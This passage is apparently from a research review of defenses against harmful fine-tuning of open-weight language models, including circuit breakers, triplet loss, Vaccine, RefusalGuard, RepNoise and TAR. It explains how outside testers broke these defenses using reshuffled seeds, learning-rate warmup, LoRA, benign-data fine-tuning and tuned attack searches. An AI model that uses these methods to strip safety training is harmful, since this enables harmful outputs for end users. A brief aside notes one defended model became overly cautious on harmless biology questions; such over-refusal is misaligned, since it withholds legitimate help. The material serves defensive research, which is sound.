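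The two models would also need to have similar refusal rates on harmful requests, and similar rates on harmless ones, before the attack, because cumulative ablation is the harder task and might push the model trained with it further toward refusing everything. A third model, trained with random directions ablated, would help show whether it matters that the ablated directions control refusal. *HARC*'s method and ART did little against fine-tuning, so a large difference between the first two models would be surprising, but neither of those defenses deliberately gave refusal independent backups.

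## Defenses that move harmful representations or hold them in place

ReFAT trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is removed, but its loss doesn't specify where harmful activations should lie. Circuit breakers and the triplet defense push activations on harmful text away from their original positions. Vaccine, T-Vaccine and RefusalGuard are instead meant to keep refusal working when fine-tuning disturbs the activations.

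These defenses act more directly on the position of harmful activations than RepNoise or ReFAT do, so they should be the best available test of whether separability matters. But circuit breakers and the triplet defense were originally tested only against attacks that leave the weights unchanged, and none of the papers introducing the five defenses reports how well harmful and harmless prompts separate after the defense is applied.

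### Turning harmful activations away

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training leaves a model still able to produce harmful answers, so little prevents it from finishing one once an attacker gets past the refusal. Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it.

The training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. With $\mathbf{h}$ for an activation in the original and $\mathbf{h}'$ for the same activation in the defended model, the loss is

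$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\text{ReLU}\left(\cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{harm}}, \mathbf{h}'_{\text{harm}})\right) + c_r\,\|\mathbf{h}_{\text{safe}} - \mathbf{h}'_{\text{safe}}\|_2.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first term is zero once the new activation on harmful text is at least 90 degrees from the old one. The second term keeps activations on harmless text where they were. During training, $c_s$ falls to half its starting value, while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same level.

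The loss never compares harmful activations with harmless ones, so the distance between them can grow or shrink. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful prompts had the activation (5, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), a distance of 4. Moving the harmful activation to (−1, 5) makes it perpendicular to its old position and increases the distance to about 4.5. Moving it to (−0.2, 1) instead gives the same loss but reduces the distance to 1.2.

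The distance probably grows in practice. Zou and colleagues trained on layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B, then compared the original and retrained models' activations on a harmful answer whose opening they had supplied. From layer 10 onward, the angle between old and new activations changed sharply, and the new activations were often much longer, although the loss doesn't reward length. But a greater distance doesn't necessarily mean a larger Cohen's $d$. Each harmful activation turns away from its own old direction rather than toward a shared new one, so the spread within the harmful group may grow too.

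The separability account concerns prompts, but the harmful training data consists of harmful answers, often with the request removed so that the model doesn't start refusing. For Llama-3, the data used to hold activations in place included refusals. Activations at the end of a harmful prompt, before the model answers, may therefore have moved very little.

The method defended very well against attacks on prompts and activations. Average compliance across unmodified harmful requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. On Llama, compliance fell from 84.9% to 3.3% under an attack that writes the beginning of the model's answer, and from 91.2% to 8.7% under one that shifts activations along refusal directions. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, barely changed, but the model refused 6.2% of ordinary user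 requests, up from 2.2%.

Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the activations alone and stopping the model whenever a probe flagged its answer as harmful. With the probe's threshold set to give about the same rate of false alarms, a linear probe cut average compliance on Llama from 32.6% to 9.0% over five test conditions. Circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. Much of the benefit was thus available from the separation that the original model already had, provided that something acted on it. (The attackers in this comparison didn't know about the probe, which makes the probe look better than it would against someone trying to evade it.)

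### Training a margin between the groups

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that circuit breakers neither explicitly separate harmful activations from harmless ones nor pull the harmful ones together. Their defense does both with a triplet loss, which penalizes the model unless an activation is closer to one reference point than to another by at least a set margin.

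With $\mathbf{c}$ for the average of the new harmful activations in a training batch and $d$ for a distance, the two main terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \text{ReLU}\left(d(\mathbf{h}'_{\text{harm}}, \mathbf{c}) - d(\mathbf{h}'_{\text{harm}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{harm}}) + m_h\right),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = \text{ReLU}\left(d(\mathbf{h}'_{\text{safe}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{safe}}) - d(\mathbf{h}'_{\text{safe}}, \mathbf{c}) + m_b\right).$$

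The harmful term pulls harmful activations toward their common center and away from their original positions. The harmless term keeps harmless activations close to their original positions and far from the harmful center. Another term keeps the model's output probabilities on harmless text close to the original ones.

Suppose the margin $m_b$ is 3 and a harmless activation stays at (1, 1). If the harmful center is at (3, 1), the distance is 2 and the loss is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. The loss reaches zero only when the distance is at least 3. The harmful activations also bunch together, so Cohen's $d$ should rise from both the wider gap and the smaller spread. This defense targets separability more directly than any other covered so far.

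Simko and colleagues set large margins of 500 for harmless activations and 1,500 for harmful ones, applied in layers 20 to 31. Their distance measure combines Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which can't exceed 2, so nearly all of the margin has to come from Euclidean distance. They don't report whether training reached these margins.

They tested the defense on Llama-3-8B with GCG, an automated search for text that breaks refusal when appended to a prompt, and with an attack that optimizes the model's input embeddings directly. The embedding attack had six tries at each of 41 harmful requests, and two automated judges scored the best result. An ablation study removed parts of the loss:

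| Defense | GCG | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 2.9% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| Triplet, without clustering or margin from harmful center | 7.1% | 92.7% | 22.0% |
| Triplet, without margin from harmful center | 1.4% | 78.0% | 7.3% |
| Full triplet | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Full triplet with adversarial training | 0% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

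Simko and colleagues trust StrongREJECT more in this case, because the HarmBench judge tends to classify an answer as harmful from its first few words, even if the rest is nonsense. Under StrongREJECT, clustering the harmful activations cut the attack's success rate from 22.0% to 7.3%. Adding the term that pushes harmless activations away from the harmful center made no clear difference, because the attack then succeeded on five requests instead of three under StrongREJECT, but the defense did better under the HarmBench judge.

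So the part of the loss that most explicitly trains separation had little detectable effect in these tests. Separation may still have mattered, because clustering also raises $d$ by shrinking the spread, and moving the harmful activations while keeping the harmless ones fixed usually widens the gap anyway.

Simko and colleagues nevertheless consider the separating term important, partly because of how well the defense carries over to disguised text. They rewrote harmful prompts and answers with random capital letters or in other languages, then compared how far the defense had moved the activations for the rewritten and original versions. A ratio near 1 means the defense moved both about equally far. The worst-case Euclidean ratio was 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.78 for the triplet loss without the separating term and 0.80 with it. The ratio reflects how far activations moved from those of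 the original model, not how far they are from harmless ones.

### Refusing under perturbed activations

Unlike circuit breakers and the triplet defense, Vaccine (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) was designed for fine-tuning attacks. Huang, Hu and Liu noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data moves a model's activations on its own safety data, which pairs harmful prompts with safe answers. They call this harmful embedding drift and measure it as the Euclidean distance between an activation before and after fine-tuning. Drift grew with the share of harmful examples, and they conjecture that it breaks refusal.

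Vaccine prepares the model for drift by simulating it. At each training step, it finds the small change to the activations that most increases the loss on safe answers, and then trains the model to give those answers despite the change:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\;\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\|\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}, \boldsymbol{\epsilon}).$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ stands for the weights, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ for the changes to the activations at all layers together, and $\rho$ for their maximum size. To a first approximation, the worst change points along the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ of the loss with respect to the activations, so $\boldsymbol{\epsilon} = \rho\,\mathbf{g}/\|\mathbf{g}\|$. For a gradient of (3, 4) and a $\rho$ of 1, the change is (0.6, 0.8) and the loss rises by about 5. In effect, Vaccine adds a penalty of $\rho\|\mathbf{g}\|$ for sensitivity to these changes.

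A model can reduce that sensitivity with or without greater separation. Suppose it refuses whenever the first entry of an activation exceeds 3. If a harmful prompt has an entry of 5, that entry can fall by 2 before the model stops refusing. Training could move harmful prompts to 6, which widens the gap to harmless prompts at 1, or lower the threshold to 2, which moves no activations. Either change increases the margin from 2 to 3. Vaccine's success would therefore be weak evidence about separability unless someone also measured separability.

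Huang and colleagues measured drift and found it smaller with Vaccine than with ordinary safety training. But activations can drift without harmful and harmless prompts becoming less separated. For example, if fine-tuning adds (3, 0) to every activation, each one drifts by 3 while the gap between the two groups stays the same.

The original experiments are also hard to interpret. The table below gives the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, most of them movie reviews to classify by sentiment. It also includes a later test from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, with different safety data:

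| Harmful share of data | Original test: ordinary safety training | Original test: Vaccine | Later test: ordinary safety training | Later test: Vaccine | Later test: T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 | 42.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | 30.9 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 71.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 |
| 40% | not tested | not tested | 79.2 | 59.9 | 48.3 |

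In the original test, the Vaccine model was 6.2 points safer than a model with ordinary safety training when the fine-tuning data contained nothing harmful. Going from 0% to 20% harmful data raised the Vaccine model's harmfulness score by 14.2 points, compared with 11.4 for the other model. This looks more like a safer starting point than greater resistance to harmful data. Even the starting point was not very safe, since the Vaccine model gave unsafe answers 43.8% of the time before any fine-tuning.

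The later test is much better evidence for Vaccine. Both models scored about 1% after fine-tuning on clean data, but when 20% of the data was harmful, Vaccine scored 26 points lower than the other model.

Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the simulated change. Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the share of unsafe answers from 54.4% to 44.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on the user's task by 5.4 points. They could have checked whether separability changes with the strength of the defense, but they tracked only the loss on safe answers.

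T-Vaccine applies the same idea to selected layers. Liu and colleagues found that perturbing roughly the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers gave an unsafe-answer rate of 14.6%, while perturbing all of them gave 23.8%. The last ten layers had small gradients on harmful answers, so T-Vaccine uses gradient size to decide where to act. If $s_\ell$ is the size of the gradient at layer $\ell$, the method selects that layer with probability

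$$p_\ell = \frac{s_\ell}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

It trains and perturbs eight layers at a time and freezes the others, which also saves memory. At 10% harmful data, it scored 15.0%, compared with 26.6% for RepNoise in the same test. The comparison on Qwen2-7B is almost uninformative, because even ordinary safety training scored only 2.6%.

The layer results fit those of Rosati and colleagues, who found that RepNoise worked almost as well when they froze layers 20 to 31 during the defense. The early and middle layers therefore seem to matter most for resistance to fine-tuning. This might be a problem for the triplet defense, which measures distances only in layers 20 to 31, although its training can still change earlier layers.

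### Preserving refusal geometry during the attack

RefusalGuard holds activations in place during the fine-tuning run itself. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri build it on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes the model's weights and instead learns small edits to its activations. Before the run, they extract a cone of refusal directions from the original model at each layer they plan to edit. They then minimize

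$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_\ell\mathbb{E}\left\|\mathbf{P}_\ell(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_\ell - \mathbf{h}_\ell)\right\|^2,$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_\ell$ is the edited activation and $\mathbf{P}_\ell$ keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. If refusal lies along the first axis, an edit of (3, 4) costs 9 and an edit of (0, 4) costs nothing. The loss contains no term for the distance between harmful and harmless activations. It only discourages edits along the directions that already carry refusal.

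To see what they needed to preserve, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tracked activations on harmful prompts while they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. By the last checkpoint, labeled 1,000, ordinary ReFT had changed the geometry a great deal and RefusalGuard much less:

| Measurement | Before | After ordinary ReFT | After RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between an activation and its refusal part | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
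| Length of the refusal part, relative to the start | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Rotation of the refusal directions (0 = none) | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Share of the training update along refusal directions | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Attack success | 7% | 41% | 12% |

The first two rows largely reflect one change. The cosine between an activation and its refusal part is the length of that part divided by the length of the whole activation. Since the cosine and the length of the refusal part both fell by about 31% under ordinary ReFT, the activations kept roughly their full length but turned away from the refusal directions. The directions also moved, and their rotation of 0.31 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees if they all turned equally.

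Fine-tuning also shifted the weight of the refusal part, which had been spread almost evenly over four coordinates, so that one coordinate carried about half. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri think this makes refusal more brittle, and they found the worst damage around layer 16. All of these measurements were made only on harmful prompts. If activations on harmless prompts turned in the same way, harmful and harmless prompts could have remained just as separable.

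Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 preserved more of the geometry, steadily reducing the rotation from 0.31 to 0.05 and attack success from 41% to 7%. Most defense papers lack this kind of graded evidence. The model's score on useful tasks fell only from 0.781 to 0.749.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning on ten examples removes refusal largely through these directions, at least when it can only edit activations. But RefusalGuard leaves the weights frozen, so the later layers keep responding to the refusal directions. An ordinary attack can change those layers until they stop responding to them. A useful control would be to protect the same number of randomly chosen directions, since any penalty on edits might slow the learning of harmful answers.

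In the main comparison, also with ten harmful examples, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report these success rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 23.0% | 26.0% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9% | 1.3% |

RepBend is a relative of circuit breakers that pushes harmful activations away by Euclidean distance and pulls them together. RefusalGuard did best, although it also lowered Llama's accuracy on math problems from 76.0% to 67.0%. It worked on harmless data too. After training on medical questions, Llama complied with 33% to 38% of harmful requests under LoRA and 4% to 5% under RefusalGuard, for a loss of 1.7 points in medical accuracy. (The 0.9% is hard to square with the experiment that varied $\lambda$, where attack success on the same model never fell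 below 7%. The two experiments may have used different test prompts.)

RefusalGuard works only if the provider controls the fine-tuning run. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the penalty, which is why Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, regard defenses of this type as mainly suited to companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. RefusalGuard is therefore more useful here as an experiment on representation geometry than as protection for an open model.

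### Opposite predictions about a wider gap

Circuit breakers and the triplet defense should be able to settle the dispute over whether separating harmful prompts more widely from harmless ones makes a fine-tuning attack easier or harder. Lee and colleagues' fragility score implies that widening the gap, at a fixed angle to the refusal direction, should reduce the number of harmful examples an attacker needs, while Tan and colleagues' view implies that it should increase that number.

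Most of the published results can't decide between them, because they come from the wrong kind of attack or lack the relevant measurement:

| Defense | Attacks in the original tests | What researchers measured in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Prompts, supplied openings, embeddings, activations | Angle to the old activations, and length |
| Triplet | Prompts, embeddings | Movement of disguised harmful text away from its old activations |
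| Vaccine | Fine-tuning on partly harmful data | Drift on safety data |
| T-Vaccine | Fine-tuning on partly harmful data | Gradient sizes by layer, but not positions |
| RefusalGuard | Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples or on harmless data | Position of harmful prompts relative to refusal directions |

A defense that works against prompts doesn't necessarily work against fine-tuning, as the defense in *HARC* showed. In the same fine-tuning test, however, undoing circuit breakers took more harmful examples than undoing plain refusal training. The comparison by Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also suggests that circuit breakers help, since they and RepBend both did far better than LoRA alone. But Asif and Mohammadi Amiri describe both as adaptation methods and don't make clear whether they applied them before or during the harmful training.

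On this evidence, pushing harmful activations away makes a model somewhat harder to break, which counts against the view that a wide gap causes fragility. The advantage has limits, since Hossain and colleagues later broke both circuit breakers and the triplet defense with tuned attacks.

The wider gap may not be why attackers need more examples, though. Circuit breakers change activations mainly on harmful answers, so the gap between harmful and harmless prompts may not have widened. They also disrupt the model's ability to continue a harmful answer, and an attacker may need the extra examples to rebuild that ability. This explanation resembles the one for RepNoise and doesn't involve separability.

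A defender of the fragility score could also argue that wide separation is dangerous when it lies along few directions. The triplet defense should then be worse than circuit breakers, because it gathers harmful activations around one center, so that a single direction accounts for most of the gap, while circuit breakers let them scatter. Nakamura found that removing one direction nearly eliminated Gemma's refusals, which gives this idea some support, though only for ablation. Simko and colleagues have already trained versions of Llama-3-8B with and without the clustering and separating terms, on the same data. Fine-tuning those versions on harmful examples and measuring $d$ at the end of the prompt as refusal fails would test both predictions with little extra work.

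Vaccine and T-Vaccine don't help determine the sign, because neither loss requires the gap to change. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) classify both as protecting a model only against changes of limited size, and find that Vaccine's protection weakens with longer training. RefusalGuard comes closer because it links whether refusal survives to whether particular directions survive, but every run starts from the same geometry, so it doesn't settle the sign either.

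## The same defenses under stronger and longer attacks

Most of the results so far come from the people who built the defense, and many come from a single attack. Since late 2024, other groups have attacked the same defenses with new random seeds, better-tuned settings and longer training, and nearly every defense they tested failed. These failures are strong evidence about how well the defenses protect a model, but much weaker evidence about the geometry of its representations, because the groups mostly didn't measure activations while refusal was breaking down.

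### One model, five shuffled attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first released in December 2024). They mostly kept to the conditions under which each defense was supposed to work, so the attacker could only fine-tune, mostly at learning rates the defenders had used. They compare this to the rating of a household safe, which certifies that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

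For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues repeated the original attack on the released Llama-2-7B-Chat model with the same code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. The original code always fed the attacker's examples to the model in the same order, so every run gave the same result. They reproduced the published scores with this fixed order, then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At learning rates of 6×10⁻⁵ and 8×10⁻⁵, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The best run's score is the one that matters for security because an attacker can keep that run and discard the others.

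Rosati and colleagues had already found that RepNoise failed with other seeds, but those seeds produced different defended models. Here, all five runs started from the same defended model, with identical activations, yet some did far more damage than others. Any score computed from the released model, such as the Geometric Fragility Score, would give the same forecast for all five runs.

This means that one attack per model is a poor basis for comparing two geometries, and many of the comparisons in the defense papers use only one. The separability account could still be right about how much training an attack needs on average.

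The training software also affected the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, keeping the model, data and settings the same, the attack broke RepNoise more consistently, and the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. The two programs differ in details that a durable defense should not depend on, such as which tokens count toward the loss.

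Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the released RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples. One set consisted of ordinary questions answered in the voice of a new persona, and another of harmless instructions selected from Alpaca. This training largely restored the model's harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues had reported a similar failure for a version with a much larger ascent weight, but the released model was the version behind their main results and had withstood 10,000 harmful examples in the original tests.

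Training on data that lacks some information shouldn't restore that information, so Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that RepNoise may never have removed it. That fits the earlier evidence that RepNoise mainly makes text resembling BeaverTails hard to learn.

### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Its main version is meant to keep a model from answering expert questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, even after an attacker fine-tunes the model. A second version is meant to preserve the model's refusals.

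The main version has two stages. The first, called random mapping, pushes activations on dangerous text toward random vectors, much as RepNoise does. In the second stage, the defender repeatedly simulates an attack of 64 fine-tuning steps and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would have gone worse. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

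$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still safe. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the activations on that text. Calculating how the result of 64 attack steps depends on the starting weights would take a lot of compute, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift. For example, if the attack moves a weight from 2 to 5, and a value slightly below 5 would reduce the loss, TAR lowers the starting weight from 2.

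Tamirisa and colleagues first tried an $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ that raises the attacker's loss. The model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attacker then recovered. They had more success rewarding high entropy, where the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over its whole vocabulary. With this objective, the simulated attacker made no progress at any of the 64 steps.

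They then ran 26 attacks on Llama-3-8B, most of them 500 steps long. After the attacks, the model defended with TAR averaged 35.2% on multiple-choice biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5%, and the model with the next best defense scored 61.3%. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

An ablation study separates the contribution of the two stages:

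| Training | Biosecurity accuracy before attack | Average after attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random mapping only | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Random mapping hid the knowledge well until someone attacked the model, but it added almost nothing to the resistance that came from the simulated attacks. Similarly, RepNoise's noise term gave no protection without gradient ascent. In both cases, scrambling the activations on harmful text wasn't enough to make the model resistant.

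In the third row, the model's accuracy on biology questions fell from 47.3% to 35.5%, which is strange because these attacks mostly trained it on biology. A defense that only slowed learning would have left accuracy unchanged or let it rise slightly, so the attacks must have been damaging the model.

### A gentler start

At least some of this damage probably came from changing the random seeds. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the released biosecurity model, running each one five times with new seeds. In the TAR paper, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%.

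They then plotted the attacker's loss during training. In two of the original attacks, it rose sharply during the first few steps because the gradients were enormous. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates were large enough to wreck the model. An attacker can avoid this by making smaller updates at first. One of the original attacks raised the learning rate gradually over 30 steps and then held it constant. Qi and colleagues raised it over 100 steps and then slowly lowered it. With this schedule, the loss fell smoothly to zero and the attack worked consistently.

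Much of TAR's resistance therefore seems to have depended on instability at the start of training. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected their first objective because it hindered the attacker only in the early steps, and the released model had a similar weakness. Both learning-rate schedules started from the same weights and therefore the same activations. If something about the geometry of those activations made the model hard to attack, it no longer did so when the attacker started with a lower learning rate.

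(An earlier release of the model had a simpler problem. Putting the biosecurity questions into Llama-3's normal chat format raised accuracy from about 25% to over 45% with no training at all. The later release fixed this but became overly cautious about harmless biology questions.)

The evidence that TAR hid knowledge without removing it is mixed. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a defended model on economics texts, and its biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Qi and colleagues used biology text that TAR was not meant to suppress, at a learning rate ten times as high, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Biology text may contain useful background for biosecurity questions, so this is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the RepNoise result, where the examples were unrelated to harm.

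The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues tested claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on 28 attacks. A later version, which cites their work and thanks several of them, claims resistance only to hundreds of steps and repeats each of its 26 attacks with three seeds. It still reports an attack in which the loss stopped falling after 200 steps and stayed above 7 for all 1,000. This may be consistent with the narrower claim, because the plateau occurred in one particular attack and a different schedule can get past it. The attacks that Qi and colleagues ran were also 1,000 steps long, so some of them might not contradict the narrower claim.

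Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR does less well against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the range used in training. Qi and colleagues point out that averaging results over attacks understates this weakness. Only two of the original 28 attacks used LoRA, which largely broke the defense, but an attacker who knew about the weakness would use LoRA every time.

TAR can be patched, but only against attacks that someone has thought of. An early version was broken by an attack that trains first on harmless text and then on dangerous text. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step simulation of this attack to TAR's training, the model's accuracy after the full 500-step attack dropped from 58.7% to 29.7%.

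The refusal version did much less. After five fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% of the time with ordinary refusal training. With circuit breakers they succeeded 84.8% of the time, so that model ended up worse than the undefended one. In *HARC*, circuit breakers kept some of their effect until about 400 harmful examples. Both results can hold, because a defense can slow an attack and still have no effect by the end of it. *HARC* tracked how many examples the attacker needed, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues measured the model after the attacks.

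### Which defense looks best depends on when the attack stops

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* introduces BECON, a defense designed to slow harmful training by changing how the loss behaves near the released weights. The paper compares BECON with other defenses on newly built BeaverTails splits, because the defender, attacker and test splits used in earlier work overlapped. It attacks Llama-2-7B with harmful data only and measures the percentage of answers to 699 harmful questions that a classifier flags.

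RepNoise beat BECON in four settings in the main comparison. The researchers reran both methods with three seeds in the two settings where its lead was largest:

| Attack | Defense | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes over the data | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| 20 passes over the data | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Learning rate 5×10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
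| Learning rate 5×10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

RepNoise won only with the first seed, the one used in the main comparison. Only three seeds were tested, and they may have affected the defense's training as well as the attack. But RepNoise's results have now varied widely across seeds in three separate sets of experiments, including its developers' own, so its best published results were partly luck.

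The same paper also varied the length of the attack, this time with a single seed:

| Passes over the data | Vaccine | RepNoise | TAR | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.57 | 13.02 | 42.63 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 30.04 | 15.74 | 54.51 | 27.47 |
| 50 | 55.08 | 43.35 | 55.08 | 50.21 |
| 100 | 59.37 | 55.79 | 54.94 | 52.50 |

Vaccine is almost the best of the four defenses after five passes and the worst after 100, though by then the differences are small. It looks better than RepNoise after five passes but worse after 20, at least with the lucky RepNoise seed. The comparison doesn't include an undefended model, so it can't show how much longer any of these defenses lasts than ordinary refusal training.

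### Attackers who tune their settings

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain and colleagues give the attacker more freedom. They tested 21 open models against nine attacks, trying 40 settings for each combination. They kept the setting that produced the most harmful model among those that lost no more than 10% of their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search could reduce Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%, and such a model may comply with harmful requests but give little useful help.

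Harmfulness here is a StrongREJECT score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. Each of the 21 models scored at least 0.74 under some attack. For 14 of them, the most effective attack was fine-tuning on prompts designed to make the model's goals conflict. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data was nearly as effective.

Five of the 21 were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defenses' own developers had released: ReFAT, circuit breakers, the triplet defense, TAR and latent adversarial training. ReFAT's developers had never reported how well it withstands fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues found partial improvements only for TAR and the triplet defense, which leaves ReFAT and circuit breakers roughly level with no defense.

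TAR had the better worst-case score of the two. Its most harmful version scored 0.12 lower than the undefended model's most harmful version, which reached 0.88. But before any attack, TAR scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from not following the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. A model that knows less will also give less convincing harmful answers, so part of TAR's advantage may come from lost knowledge rather than resistance to the attack.

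The triplet defense preserved the model's general ability but did not protect it against malicious attacks. Under those attacks, the defended model's average score was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's, and its worst score was 0.87. The defense did help when the fine-tuning data was harmless, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26.

That last result is relevant to the disagreement over whether a wide gap between harmful and harmless activations protects a model or makes it more vulnerable. In the fragility score, which Lee and colleagues also tested on harmless data, a wider gap at a fixed angle counts as a sign of fragility. Training with the triplet loss widens the gap, yet the resulting model was less fragile, though I would not put much weight on this.

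Hossain and colleagues didn't measure the gap at the end of the prompt or the angle to the refusal direction, so this model's fragility score might have been low. The evidence also comes from a single model.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defenses using the settings recommended in the original papers and applied them to three models. The triplet defense again ended within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On Llama, T-Vaccine reduced MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the attacked models still averaged 0.70 or more for harmfulness.

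The defenses did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. The clearest case is Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated step of training on harmful data makes little progress. After some tuning, Booster cut the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR ever kept harmfulness below 0.82.

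The separability account concerns how much training an attack needs, but the benchmark records the worst outcome an attacker can reach, regardless of how much training it took. If a defense doubled the number of steps needed and the search allowed that many, the defended model would score no better than an undefended one. The account could therefore be true even if every defended model ended up fully broken.

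Defenses seem to add modest resistance. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses hold for several hundred.

### Letting the attack run

*A Few Steps Further* comes closer to providing the evidence needed for the account, because Zloczower and colleagues tracked harmfulness throughout each attack. They applied six defenses to four models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B) and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Each run used LoRA to train the model on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They tested the model at 21 points during each run, and attacked and tested undefended models in the same way.

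The six defenses don't include RepNoise, and only one of them, Vaccine, acts mainly on activations. The other five work by other means to change how the model responds to harmful training, and two of those are meant to make the model stop working if someone trains it on harmful data.

Harmfulness on the StrongREJECT scale was higher at the end of training than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. An increase in every run is weak evidence against the defenses, because thousands of steps of training on harmful answers will nearly always raise the score a little. The smallest increase was only 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

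When Llama-2 was defended with Vaccine, the attack at the highest learning rate produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one the defender had released. Harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and average accuracy on four general benchmarks rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

The exception was VAA, which perturbs the weights during safety training and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. With VAA, Zephyr's harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate, but its accuracy started at 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, and fell to 0.378 at the highest rate. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.363 before falling to 0.241, and accuracy dropped from 0.455 to 0.255 over the run. Here the attack seems to have broken the model along with the defense, which is still a partial success for the defender.

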